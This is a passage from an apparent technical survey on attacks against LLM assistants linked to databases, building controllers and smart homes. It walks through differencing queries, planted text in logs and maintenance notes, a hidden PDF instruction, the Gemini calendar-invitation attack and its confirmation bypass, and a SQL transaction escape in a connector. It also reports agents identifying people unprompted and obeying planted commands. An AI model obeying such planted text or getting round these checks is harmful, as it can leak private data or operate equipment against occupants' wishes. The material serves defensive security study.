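| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 32% | 4% |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% |
| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 8% |

Any unauthorised effect counted as a success, so some of these attacks may have revealed only part of a record. Wang and colleagues also link both techniques to database logins with excessive permissions. Restricting those permissions might have prevented some of the leaks, so the percentages don't measure the success rate of differencing alone.

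### What the model adds to a patient analyst

An analyst with SQL access could do the same subtraction, and software can find subtler attacks without a language model. *QueryCheetah* (2024) automated the search for ways to infer a person's sensitive attribute from Diffix, a query system that adds noise to its answers to protect privacy.

Compared with a dashboard that shows only floor totals, though, the model adds a risk. The dashboard has no total for "every office except number 6", so a tenant can't subtract it from the floor total to get office 6's figure. A text-to-SQL system lets any account holder define any group. Any other tool for writing free-form queries would do the same, so this part of the risk comes more from the freedom to choose groups than from the model's intelligence.

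An agent could also help by planning the sequence of questions, so the attacker doesn't need to know how. The results for DB-GPT with DeepSeek support this, since attacks succeeded 40% of the time when the agent was given a single goal and 44% when the attacker chose every question. With the three other models, attackers who knew how to split up the task still had an advantage. Their sequences succeeded 16% to 32% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for those the agent planned. One likely reason is that a single request reveals its purpose and the model can refuse it, while each step of a sequence looks harmless. Wang and colleagues don't report how many failures were refusals, so the models may also have planned badly.

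The evidence that models replace expertise is better for a related task, identifying the people behind anonymous records. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had published without names. The attacker knows a few of someone's ratings, with slightly wrong scores and dates, and must find that person among 1,000 anonymous records. With only two known ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time from general instructions. A specialised algorithm managed 56.0%, or 60.2% with a looser setting for dates, and Claude 4.5 managed 53.3%. With four or more ratings, every method exceeded 90%, so the model adds most when the attacker knows few ratings.

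Ko and colleagues also found that agents can identify people without being asked to. In a benchmark of invented records, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases when given a harmless analysis task. A privacy instruction in the prompt suppressed this, but the agents did worse at their tasks. In a building, a manager might ask why energy use rose on Saturdays, and an agent that can also read the room bookings might reply with an employee's name.

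### Minimum groups, budgets and noise

Wang and colleagues mention three kinds of defence against these leaks, without testing them. The simplest is a minimum group size, a rule that refuses any figure covering fewer than, say, five offices. It doesn't stop the tenant's attack, because the two totals covered 12 and 11 offices. A stricter rule could also refuse a total if it differs from an earlier one by fewer than five offices. The tenant can get around that with three questions:

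- offices 1 to 6: 30.1 kilowatt-hours
- offices 6 to 12: 35.8
- offices 1 to 12: 61.4

The first two totals both include office 6, so adding them and subtracting the third gives that office's own value, 30.1 + 35.8 − 61.4 = 4.5. This works even though every group has at least six offices and any two groups differ by at least five offices.

An operator could instead allow questions only about fixed groups that don't overlap, such as whole floors. This blocks both versions of the attack but also rules out some useful questions. An attacker who knows when someone is away could still learn something about that person. *Digital Privacy Under Attack* (2023) describes an attack on electricity meters that uses a person's presence or absence to infer their readings. A tenant could likewise compare the floor's total on an ordinary day with its total on a day when the occupant of office 6 was on holiday,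 although other people's habits would make the result less precise.

A query budget limits how much a user can learn in total. Limiting the number of questions would not help here, because differencing needs only two. *PlanTwin* (2026) proposes keeping a separate running total for each object. Each newly disclosed field adds an amount that depends on how much it helps to identify the object, and the software blocks any disclosure that would push the total past a threshold. The paper presents this as a practical rule without a full mathematical guarantee. To stop differencing, the software would have to treat a query for the total without office 6 as partly about office 6. It would also have to consider users together, because one tenant can ask for the full total while a colleague asks for the total without office 6. But one user can use up a shared budget, as with a shared quota.

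Differential privacy does come with a guarantee. It adds random noise to each answer, so that the answer would be almost as likely if one person's data were missing. Formally, take any two databases D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible answers. A method M satisfies the definition if

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε means more noise. In the example, one office's data for one day takes the place of one person's data. If the software counts at most 10 kilowatt-hours per office and uses an ε of 1, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 10 ÷ 1 = 10 kilowatt-hours. When the tenant subtracts one noisy total from the other, the average error is 15 kilowatt-hours, which hides the office's 4.5 kilowatt-hours.

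The noise also makes answers to legitimate questions less accurate. An error of 10 kilowatt-hours is about 16% of the floor's 61.4, but only 0.5% of the whole building's 2,000. Differential privacy therefore suits questions about large groups. A manager looking for one stuck valve needs exact room readings, and access to those has to be controlled by permissions.

Added noise protects a hidden value less when an attacker can repeat questions. In *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026), an attacker's error in reconstructing a hidden value fell to 12.3% after 4 queries, 8.6% after 8 and 5.9% after 16 when each answer had fresh noise. Differential privacy therefore needs its own budget, which limits the sum of the ε values of successive answers. When the total reaches the limit, the system has to stop giving new answers about the same data, but it can still repeat an old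 answer with the same noise. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) found a similar pattern with disguised prices and costs in prompts. Leakage kept growing when every query used a new disguise, but not when the same disguise was reused.

Even a strict daily budget can't hide a routine. If the tenant repeated the two questions about each of 250 working days, the average of the differences would be off by only about 1 kilowatt-hour, which is accurate enough to reveal office 6's usual energy use. An operator could set one budget for the whole year, but then each day's figure would need far more noise.

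*PIMENTO* (2026) points out that in text-to-SQL, the model's choice of query can itself leak private data if it depends on that data, so the choice needs the same protection as the answer. The choice depends on private data when the prompt contains sample values, as in Kim and Yoo's baseline. *PIMENTO* also notes that one question often has several correct SQL versions, so the software can choose the one whose result is least affected by any single person's data, which needs less noise.

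Where the operator adds noise affects both privacy and the usefulness of the data. Jia and colleagues distort the occupancy counts before the heating system receives them, which protects people even from the building's manager, but the noise must be carefully designed to keep the control close to optimal. Gao and colleagues found that adding noise to every sensor stream spoiled useful predictions of temperature and carbon dioxide, and that an attacker could adapt by retraining. For a question-answering system, it is usually better to keep the stored readings exact and add noise only to answers for roles that don't need precise figures.

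### How strangers get text into building records

Permitted queries can also return false information that someone planted. A tenant may be able to name a smart plug, and a contractor can write a maintenance note. *SmartIntent* (2026), a design for building automation, sends the model each device's name, room and current state with every request, so a name that someone typed once enters the prompt again and again. (Text that makes a model operate a device is a separate danger.)

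People without an account can get text into network logs, for example by choosing the domain and host names in their traffic. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists domain names, web addresses and attempted user names among the log fields that an attacker can fill without credentials. Refusing a login doesn't keep the text out, because the log records the failed attempt. Logs ought to record such strings faithfully, as *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out, but the strings become a risk when a language model reads them.

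The security company LevelBlue showed that text planted in the record of a failed login can make a model report a false network address and computer name for the machine that tried to log in.

Pandey and Bhujang measured how often this works by planting text in records of attacks and asking GPT-4o-mini to classify or summarise them. Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack classified as harmless. False claims of authority, such as a fake note from an administrator, succeeded 68% of the time. Text that imitated the end of the log followed by an official verdict spoiled 96% of summaries, usually by making the model leave out or play down the attack. Software that looks only for records wrongly labelled "harmless" would miss nearly all of those summaries.

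GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model, but *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 83.4% for planted text across three commercial models. Splitting the text over several log entries, which defeats filters that check one entry at a time, still worked 76.4% of the time. An agent with tools may also carry out planted commands. *LogJack* (2026) tested agents that repair cloud systems, and Llama 3.3 70B carried out such commands in 86.2% of the trials in which it could act.

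### From a planted note to a postponed repair

The manager wants to know whether the filter in a ventilation unit needs replacing. A sensor measures the drop in air pressure across the filter, and this drop grows as dirt collects. The limit is 250 pascals, and last week's readings averaged 280.

Someone who wants the unit to fail has submitted a maintenance note claiming that the sensor reads too high and that its values should be multiplied by 0.8. The data agent looks up the readings, finds the note and applies the correction. It reports an average of 280 × 0.8 = 224 pascals, comfortably below the limit, and the manager postpones the replacement.

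Every query was allowed, and the stored readings are still correct. An alarm that uses the raw value would go off, but the manager might dismiss it after reading the agent's answer. The note also doesn't look like an attack, because engineers often write genuine notes about badly calibrated sensors.

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues used plausible explanations of this kind to attack agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. They sent faulty requests whose text ended up in the error logs. The text gave a false cause for the fault and a harmful "repair", such as going back to an older, insecure version of a program. The agents chose the attacker's repair in 90% of 180 trials. Ten standard prompt injections all failed in the setting that had been easiest to attack, and the agents often recognised them as malicious.

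The agents also made the false diagnosis more convincing by looking up details that a person could check and find correct, such as the exact version of the server software, and adding them to their reports. The tests used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the newer of the two resisted somewhat better, so current models may do better still. But recognising suspicious commands would not be enough, because the planted texts contain an explanation that could be true.

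### Results for misleading evidence and planted queries

Wang and colleagues tested planted text in business databases. For the first four rows of the table, an attack succeeded if the agent's answer came within 10% of the false figure the attacker wanted. For planted SQL, any unauthorised effect counted as a success.

| What the attacker plants | Databricks | BigQuery | Open-source agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
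| A false rule in a document that conflicts with the database | 80% | 84% | 0–100% |
| A forged policy document that looks newer or more complete | 80% | 88% | 8–68% |
| False information in a file that the agent converts and stores | 44% | Not tested | 8–76% |
| False information in a database comment or note | 24% | 8% | 0–40% |
| SQL in a database field, for the agent to copy into a query | 0% | 24% | 0–48% |

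The agents accepted claims in documents far more often than claims in database fields. A false service report uploaded as a file is therefore more dangerous than the note about the filter sensor. Wang and colleagues say this is because agents often didn't read the planted fields during ordinary analysis. That explanation is less reassuring for maintenance, since an agent asked about a filter has good reason to read the notes on it.

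Wang and colleagues obtained BigQuery's 84% and 88% by giving its agent the planted documents as plain text, bypassing the step that would normally extract the text from a file. The figures show how readily the agent accepted what a document said once it had the text. The complete service might do better or worse.

Changing the model had mixed effects. In DB-GPT, the false rule succeeded 52% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2 and only 8% to 12% with the other three models. The forged policy worked slightly more often with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (44%) than with DeepSeek (36%). Planted SQL succeeded 24% of the time with DeepSeek, but 44% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 48% with GPT-5.2. Perhaps the more capable models were better at using the SQL they found, but the study doesn't establish the reason. A database login with narrow permissions limits what a copied query can reach, but the query can still change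 the figure that the user sees.

### Tracking where each item came from

Wang and colleagues recommend that data agents record the source and authority of every item they use. The agent's answer could then read "224 pascals, after a correction from an unverified note; 280 without it", so the manager would know what to check. The software could also enforce an order of precedence, for example by applying corrections only from a calibration table that authorised engineers maintain, and showing free-text notes to the manager without using them in calculations.

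Labels in the prompt are a weaker version of this. When Pandey and Bhujang marked each log field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data, the success rate of the imitation verdicts in summaries fell only from 96% to 75%. It is safer to use ordinary code to decide which sources may affect a figure. Pasquini and colleagues went further. Before the agent read the log, they substituted a neutral label such as "User#12" for every field that an outsider could fill, and none of their attacks then succeeded. This works for logs because diagnosing a fault rarely depends on the exact text a visitor typed. A maintenance note's information is in its text, so hiding the text would also hide genuine warnings.

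The software also has to record the source of each field, not just of each row. A network log comes from a trusted monitoring program, but a stranger may have chosen the host name inside it. If the software records only that the row came from the monitor, it will trust the stranger's text as much as the monitor's own data.

A perfect record of sources doesn't show whether a statement is true. An authorised engineer can enter the wrong correction, two legitimate sources may disagree, and a contractor with no authority can be right about a faulty sensor. Someone can also hold a heat source next to a thermometer, and the record will correctly trace the false reading to a genuine sensor.

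Other evidence can help expose planted notes. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests checking whether one source accounts for an unusual share of a statistic, which would expose a single account that had written most of the notes behind an answer. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends comparing different signals and taking independent measurements. For example, a clogged filter reduces airflow or makes the fan work harder, so an attacker who planted one note would also have to account for those readings. If the readings contradict the note, a technician can open the unit and look at the filter.

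## Flaws in the connectors that link models to databases and controllers

A false note about a filter does no harm until a person or program acts on it. If the assistant can also operate equipment, planted text can change something physical before anyone reads the answer. Whether that can happen depends mostly on the connector.

A connector gives the model a list of tools, such as "run a query" or "write a value", and the parameters each one takes. The model outputs the name of a tool and values for its parameters. The connector then runs the tool using its own database login or its own connection to the building's network. The model itself has no login or network connection.

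Prompt injection can make a model ignore an instruction never to change a setpoint, but it can't add a tool for writing setpoints to a connector that lacks one. The connector's permissions therefore limit the possible harm. The usual rule for choosing them is least privilege, which gives each program only the access its job needs.

### Anthropic's PostgreSQL connector

In November 2024 Anthropic published an example connector for PostgreSQL, a widely used relational database. It was meant to let a model look up the schema and run any query that didn't change data.

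Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains why the restriction failed. The connector ran the model's SQL inside a read-only transaction, a group of statements during which PostgreSQL refuses any change. But the software that carried the SQL to the database accepted several statements at once. If one of them ended the transaction early, PostgreSQL ran the rest with the login's full permissions. In Datadog's example, a user gives a chatbot the exact text of such a query to run, and it deletes all the tables in the database.

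Datadog classes the flaw as SQL injection, although the connector was designed to run any SQL it received. An attacker could submit commands directly and only had to escape the transaction in which the connector ran them.

The patch made the connector send SQL in a form that can hold only one statement and close its database connection after every query. Closing the connection matters because the original connector reused open connections for later requests, possibly from other users. An attacker who escaped the transaction could set a connection's time limit to one millisecond, and almost every later query on that connection would fail until the connector replaced it. A restricted database account doesn't prevent this, because PostgreSQL lets any account change the time limit for its own session. An attacker could presumably also remove a time limit that an operator had set to stop resource-heavy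 queries.

An outside researcher reported the flaw eight days after the connector's release. Datadog found it independently and sent Anthropic a report and a patch in April 2025. Zed Industries, a software company that maintains its own version, applied the patch within days. Anthropic corrected its source code and archived the connector on 29 May, then marked it as deprecated in July. Datadog published its account six weeks after the connector's retirement, although Kim and Yoo write that the retirement followed public disclosure. The corrected code never reached the package that people install, which was still vulnerable when Datadog published.

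People kept installing Anthropic's archived Postgres server. Datadog counted 21,000 downloads a week from the main package library in August 2025. A 2026 copy of Socket's *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres* gives 63,270 a week. Pauly's *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs* reports a rise from 100,059 a month in November 2025 to 312,391 five months later. Pauly sells a competing product, but Socket's figure is about 274,000 a month, so the two roughly agree. Neither figure is the number of users, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly and many downloads are for demonstrations.

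Pauly thinks the warning is in the wrong place. It appears with the archived source code, which someone following an old tutorial may never visit, and the installation command still works. The article also shows that news of the flaw had spread poorly. It lists many faults in the connector, including the lack of a time limit, yet it states that the read-only transaction stops an agent from deleting a table, which Datadog had disproved months earlier.

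### Read-only modes and read-only accounts

The connector switches on read-only mode, and the flaw let an attacker switch it off. If the connector had logged in with a restricted database account, an attacker could still have ended the transaction, but the deletion would have failed. The database itself enforces such an account's limits, so an attacker can't switch them off in this way. Datadog recommends a restricted account in any case.

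Several other connectors have had similar flaws since then. ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and MySQL databases, offered models a tool for read-only queries. Sawicki's *CVE-2026-48774* reports that the tool checked the SQL against a weak list of forbidden terms, then sent it over a connection that accepted several statements, so a harmful statement could follow a harmless one. Akamai found that a connector for the database Apache Pinot checked only that a query began with SELECT. According to HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, the list of forbidden operations in AWS Labs' PostgreSQL connector omitted a function that changes settings. AWS Labs fixed the flaw in June 2026.

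The restricted mode of Postgres MCP Pro, one of the connectors that Kim and Yoo compared with their own, also turned out to have a security gap. Forkast advises operators not to treat that mode as a security boundary and to use a database account without permission to read files on the server.

The flaws keep recurring because SQL is a large language, and a filter that looks for dangerous queries, such as SecureMCP's pattern filter, has to recognise every form they can take. A list of permitted tables and operations is easier to get right. Microsoft (2026) describes a design for its SQL MCP Server in which an administrator lists each table and stored procedure that the connector exposes. The administrator can also give columns aliases, which keeps their real names out of the prompt.

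Database permissions don't protect data if the connector logs in with an account that is exempt from them. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* notes that MCP doesn't bypass the database's rules about which rows a user may read, but that a connector may run with higher privileges, as it did in the case under discussion. An operator therefore has to check both the database's rules and which account the connector uses.

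### A hidden instruction in a PDF

The PostgreSQL attack relied on a programming mistake, which a patch could correct. In July 2025, the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet demonstrated an attack that worked on a connector with no such mistake (*From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, 2025).

The connector was an open-source program for Siemens WinCC V8, which operators use to monitor and control industrial equipment. WinCC stores each measurement or switch position as a named value called a tag, and the connector let a model read and write tags.

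In the scenario, an engineer uses Claude's desktop program both for the plant and for ordinary work such as email. Someone sends the engineer a PDF that looks like a request for a pay rise but also contains an instruction to switch on a pump. The instruction is in tiny white letters on a white background, encoded so that a person can't read it at a glance. When asked for a summary, Claude Sonnet 4 summarised the pay request correctly but also called the connector's tool for writing tags. The program didn't ask for approval because the engineer, tired of such requests, had clicked "always accept".

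The target was a simple stand-in for WinCC that the researcher had built, so no Siemens software received the command and no pump ran. The damaged machines in the article are fictional. The test does show that a commercial model could find an encoded sentence in a document, decode it and act on it through a working connector.

The article doesn't give the number of attempts or a success rate. It also doesn't show that the command would have got past a real plant's safeguards, such as controller logic that refuses to start a pump at the wrong time. The attacker knew the exact name of the pump's tag, which an outsider would have to find out or get the model to look up. In a November 2025 follow-up, veganmosfet (2025) tested several models on a similar target, with the planted text on a web page, and reported that all of them failed. The agent in that test was the researcher's own simple program,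 which may have lacked the protections of commercial products. Newer models probably resist this kind of text more often.

Stealing data through a model usually requires three conditions, which Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send the data out. The researcher notes that only two conditions were needed here, planted text and a model that could take actions. An attacker who wants to start a pump doesn't need to receive any data.

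The article recommends making connectors read-only by default, asking the user to confirm every action and treating documents as hostile. Read-only access is the strongest of these, since the engineer in the story had already dismissed the confirmation prompt. The engineer could also have kept plant control separate from email, because a program that controls a plant does not need to open email. That separation is harder in a building, where the manager wants the assistant to read tenants' repair requests.

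### Connectors for BACnet

Developers have built similar connectors for building equipment. *BACnet MCP Server*, a page on the public Python software library PyPI, documents one that reached version 0.4.0 in September 2026. The connector has one tool for reading a value from a BACnet device and another for writing one. For each command, the model can choose the device's network address, the item to change and the new value. An installer can give devices names such as "Boiler" and "Valve", but the tools also accept other addresses.

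Every parameter of the write tool has a default value, so a call with no arguments is still a valid command. It sets the first adjustable number on the default device to 1. A model could therefore change a setting by mistake, even without an attacker.

The connector's authentication is optional. By default, only programs on the same machine can reach it, but the documentation gives a command for running it in a container, which normally opens it to other machines on the network. Requiring a login would stop an intruder from calling the connector directly, but not attacks that use planted text, because the building's own assistant sends those commands.

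Ecosyste.ms' *rusty-bacnet-mcp* (2026) describes a second connector that can write setpoints. It can also discover the devices on a network, so an attacker wouldn't need to know their names. The first version of a third connector, brick-bacnet-mcp on PyPI, is deliberately read-only. All three projects are small, and the first connector had only four stars (a rough measure of interest) on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms' *BACnet MCP Server*. These projects are evidence of how easily someone can give a model control of a building, but they don't show that many people have done so.

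### What a BACnet device checks

A write command to a BACnet device must identify the item to change, the item must be writable, and the new value must be of the right type. In most installations, the device doesn't check who sent the command. *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* (Manzella and Hastings, 2026) reports that any device on the network can read and write values and issue commands. In *Breaking BACnet*, Krstic (2025) tested six commercial controllers and found no authentication and no audit trail for the commands that changed live setpoints.

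This follows from how the standard's designers saw the problem. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *BACnet or “BADnet”?* that BACnet requires a secure network and doesn't try to protect devices from attackers already on it. That approach was easier to justify when building networks weren't connected to other networks. Manzella and Hastings cite a count of roughly 31,000 internet-connected BACnet devices in the United States.

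BACnet Secure Connect, a newer version of the BACnet protocol, adds encryption and certificates that identify each machine, but few buildings use it. Its protection also ends at the router that connects to the older wiring many field devices still use.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well building products handle faulty messages. Some fields in BACnet messages can hold values that the standard doesn't allow. For example, one field can hold numbers up to 255, but only those up to 127 are valid. If a device doesn't check for this, a number above 127 may crash it or do worse. The researchers sent large numbers of such messages to 20 products from nine manufacturers, for ten hours each, and watched for failures.

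The researchers found 26 flaws, 18 in the 15 BACnet products and 8 in five products that use KNX, another building standard. They found none in three of the BACnet products. Manufacturers confirmed 24 of the flaws, including 17 in BACnet products. Nine of those 17 received CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of security flaws.

In the tests, a Siemens module that links sensors and equipment to the network forwarded an attacker's message to an alarm device, which accepted it. A router stopped passing on any messages until someone unplugged it and plugged it back in, which in a real building could delay a smoke or gas alert. In another test, faulty messages from the older wiring crashed management software protected by Secure Connect, even though the attacker had no valid certificate. The attacker in these tests had access to the wiring. Zhang and colleagues consider this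 realistic because the wiring often runs behind wall panels in places such as hotel rooms.

### LonTalk over the internet

LonTalk, an older building protocol that manufacturers have adapted to run over ordinary computer networks, shares these problems with BACnet. The security company Claroty studied that adaptation in *The Risky Road Bringing Building Management Systems Online*, published in April 2026. Messages can carry a signature made with a secret key, but on many devices exposed to the internet the signature was switched off or the key was still the default, all zeros. Controllers from the manufacturer Loytec accept a restart command over this channel with no further check.

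Claroty also warns that an attacker who captures one signed message can search for the key offline. The search is practical only if the key is easy to guess, because a random key of that length has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try.

The affected devices are often gateways that connect several protocols, including BACnet, so an attacker who controls one can reach equipment that doesn't use LonTalk. Later that month, Claroty's *Exploiting EnOcean SmartServer to Attack Connected Building Management Systems* described a way to take complete control of one such gateway without logging in. The device inserted the time zone from an incoming message into a system command, so it also ran any commands the sender had added to that field. EnOcean has released a fix.

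### What the connector adds

None of these protocol weaknesses needs a language model. The comparison with a fixed dashboard separates them from the risks that a connector creates.

| Attack | With a well-built dashboard | Risk added by a connector that can write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone on the building's network changes a setpoint | Works | None |
| Someone with access to the wiring crashes a router | Works on vulnerable models | None |
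| Someone on the internet takes over an exposed, unpatched gateway | Works | None |
| A stranger's email or repair request leads to a changed setpoint | Fails: the text can't become a command | Yes |
| An employee uses the assistant to change equipment outside their job | Fails: their screens have no control for it | Yes, if the connector doesn't check the employee's role |

The connector builds its own messages and the model supplies only a few of the contents, so it probably doesn't expose the flaws that Zhang and colleagues found. But an attacker can turn off a fan with an ordinary write command, without sending a malformed message.

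The connector's position adds risk. A building that keeps its BACnet network separate from the internet relies on that separation to stop strangers from sending commands to its devices. If a model reads text from strangers and can use a connector on that network, a stranger may be able to trigger a command through the model without connecting to the network, and the devices will receive it as a valid command from a machine that belongs there.

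Better protocols won't close this route by themselves. Under Secure Connect, the connector would have a valid certificate, which proves that a command came from the connector's machine but not whose text led to it. Monitoring may not help much either. Manzella and Hastings tested five anomaly detectors on a simulated ventilation network. The best had F1 scores above .99 for message floods and scanning, but scores for altered settings and false readings were only about .77. A single unwanted command from a connector that sends commands every day would probably be even harder to detect.

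### Limiting a connector to equipment

Ordinary BACnet has no equivalent of a restricted database account, so something else must limit what a connector can do to equipment.

The simplest limit is to keep the assistant off the BACnet network. It can answer the manager's question about warm rooms from readings the server has stored, so it needs only a database account that can read those tables. Planted text could still cause a wrong answer, but the assistant would have no way to move a valve.

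If the manager also wants to adjust temperatures through the assistant, the connector needs a much narrower tool than one that writes any value to any address. The tool could accept only a room from a fixed list and a temperature between, say, 19 and 25°C, and look up the device's address itself. An attacker who misled the model could then make some offices uncomfortable but couldn't switch off a fan or silence an alarm. The tool should also have no default values, so that an incomplete call fails.

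The connector's own code may have flaws, as the PostgreSQL case shows. A separate gateway between the connector and the controllers could check every command against the same list of rooms and temperatures. The gateway has to be the connector's only path to the equipment, or a compromised connector could bypass it.

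## Smart-home assistants that act on other people's words

A tool that can only set listed rooms to between 19 and 25°C may be enough for an office, but people expect more from an assistant at home. It may control the lights, heating, blinds and vacuum cleaner, and read its owner's calendar and messages. Much of what it reads or hears comes from other people, and some of that looks or sounds like a command.

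### From a calendar invitation to an open window

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used calendar invitations to make Google's assistant, Gemini, open the windows of an apartment, start its boiler and turn on its lights. They attacked only their own accounts, but a real attacker would have needed just the victim's email address.

Gemini at that time had a main model, which planned each task, and several narrower agents that the main model could call. One agent read the calendar, and another controlled devices through Google Home, the company's smart-home system. The attack had four steps:

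1. The attacker sends an invitation with an instruction in its title. Under some calendar settings, Google Calendar stores the event without waiting for the owner to accept it.
2. The owner asks Gemini about the day's meetings. The calendar agent fetches the events, including the planted one.
3. The titles enter the main model's context, which is the text it works from for the rest of the conversation. The planted instruction is to do nothing yet and to operate the device after a later, ordinary reply.
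4. The owner thanks Gemini. The main model calls the Google Home agent, and the window opens.

The delay got around a Google safeguard that barred agents from starting one another and kept each agent's working text private. The main model could still call any agent, and it needed the calendar agent's output to answer the question. That output brought the attacker's text into the conversation, where it remained when the owner spoke again and the main model planned its next step.

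A calendar app without a language model would have displayed the title as text, so all of this risk comes from the model. The windows and boiler were real, unlike the pump in the industrial demonstration.

Nassi and colleagues list 14 scenarios, three of which involve appliances. The others include deleting appointments, reading abuse aloud, revealing the phone's location, starting a video call and leaking email subjects. The evidence is weaker for three of the 14. For disinformation, they rely on someone else's earlier demonstration, and they say the same technique could be used for phishing and a self-spreading email attack. The paper gives no success rates, so it shows that the appliance attacks can work but not how reliably.

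Owners can set Google Calendar to add invitations only from known senders. That would stop many strangers, but the researchers also consider attacks by a spouse, a boss or a former friend, whose invitations would still get through.

### Minor effects and critical risks

The researchers rated each scenario with a method adapted from a car security standard. The method combines the likelihood of an attack with its impact, which is the worst of four separate ratings.

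| Action | Operational | Financial | Safety | Privacy | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening windows | Minor | Negligible | Severe | Critical | Critical |
| Starting the boiler | Minor | Minor | Moderate | Negligible | High |
| Switching lights | Minor | Minor | Moderate | Negligible | High |

The operational effects are minor because the owner can easily close the window or turn off the boiler. The overall ratings are higher because an open window could let in a burglar or allow someone to photograph the occupant. The risk of being photographed only raises the window's rating from "very high" to "critical", but even that is a little strained, since people can take pictures through glass.

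The likelihood rating measures how easy an attack is, not how many people try it. It is the average of six scores, each from 0 to 3, for things such as the equipment, skill and preparation an attack requires. By the researchers' description, the appliance attacks average 2.5, which counts as "very likely".

Nassi and colleagues conclude that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. Their list has 10 such threats out of 14, or 71%. Counting the video call twice, because they triggered it through both an invitation and an email, would give 11 out of 15, which would match the 73%.

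### Google's fixes, and how one of them failed

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google added new defences before they published their work. In June 2025 Google listed five layers of defence: classifiers that look for planted instructions, security reminders in the model's prompt, removal of suspicious links, confirmation by the user, and notices to users about security measures. Nassi and colleagues note that these defences were absent or ineffective when they ran their attacks. The most relevant change for appliances was that Gemini would ask for explicit approval before risky operations, including device control.

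The researchers also estimated how far a good set of defences would reduce the risk. Their set, which differs from Google's, includes stricter separation between agents, fixed checks on what agents receive and produce, and a ban on launching agents after the assistant has read outside material. They judged that an attacker would then need expert skill, a cluster of graphics processors and months of preparation. This lowered their rating of the window attack from critical to medium risk, and of the boiler and lights attacks to low.

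Those figures are based on judgement rather than tests, and a small change could alter the risk rating. The six scores now average 1.17, just below the 1.2 needed to count as "moderately likely". If the attack needed slightly less skill than the researchers assumed, one score would rise by a point, bringing the average to 1.33 and returning the window attack to high risk.

Less than two months after Google described its fixes to the researchers, Yair, of SafeBreach, got past them. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) reports that the original delayed trigger now failed in every attempt, which is good evidence that Google had closed that route. But Yair found that text planted in a phone notification could make the confirmation check accept a "yes" that the user had meant for something else. Gemini then opened the windows again. Yair had no inside knowledge of the check and worked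 out its behaviour by trial and error.

SafeBreach reported this to Google on 17 August 2025, and on 14 November Google confirmed that better classifiers had stopped it. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone has used the technique in a real attack. The fix runs on Google's servers, so owners don't have to install anything. They can also stop Gemini from reading their notifications.

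### The assistant in late 2026

Going by Google's account, both published attacks are therefore blocked, but Google does not claim to have solved the general problem. In April 2026 it wrote that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

Gemini for Home, the version of Gemini for speakers and displays, is becoming more widely available. It is still optional, but *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays in August* (Schenck, 2026) reports that it will fully replace the older Google Assistant on home devices on 2 August 2027. According to Google's release notes (2026), the company moved it to the newer Gemini 3.1 model in May and opened early access to existing users in all 19 countries where it had launched, except for some business and child accounts.

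Since May, owners have also been able to describe a scene in words, such as a delivery or a car entering the driveway, and have any connected device respond when a camera detects it. A stranger can then trigger the device by staging the scene. This is less dangerous than the calendar attack, because the owner has already chosen what the device will do and the stranger controls only when it does it. An owner would still be unwise to have the garage open when a courier arrives.

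Google has also worked on unintended voice commands. Its notes for April and June describe Gemini as better at ignoring irrelevant speech. *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* (McNeal, 2026) reports fewer accidental activations after another update. Google gives no error rates for these improvements, so it is hard to tell how often Gemini still responds to a television.

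### Television, screen text and talk between people

An assistant with a microphone and a camera takes in television speech, words on screens and conversations between people, even when no one is attacking it. It has to work out whether someone is speaking to it and whether that person wants it to act. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested other models on this problem.

The researchers scripted 19 scenes and acted them out in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. Two were still images used only to test occupancy detection. The other 17 were video clips, each paired with a possible action such as turning off a light, phoning a contact or raising an emergency alert. For each clip, a system had to take the action, block it or ask the user.

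In 14 clips the right choice was not to act, because people were talking to each other, a television or screen displayed something like a command, or someone did yoga in a pose that resembled a fall. In the other three the right choice was to act, because two contained clear commands to the assistant and one showed a real fall.

Zhang and colleagues compared simple detectors with nine configurations of multimodal models, which take in images or sound as well as text. The detectors react to a wake word, a body position or certain words on a screen. One configuration had the same model vote three times. Another gave three "specialists" separate questions about who was being addressed, safety and authorization. In a third, called arbitration, another model judged between the decisions of a vision model and an audio-visual one.

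| System | Acted when it should not (of 14) | Acted when it should (of 3) | Asked the user (of 17) | Scored correct (of 17) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple detectors | 14 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Vision model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Vision model with scene description | 1 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Vision model with speech transcript | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Audio-visual model | 1 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
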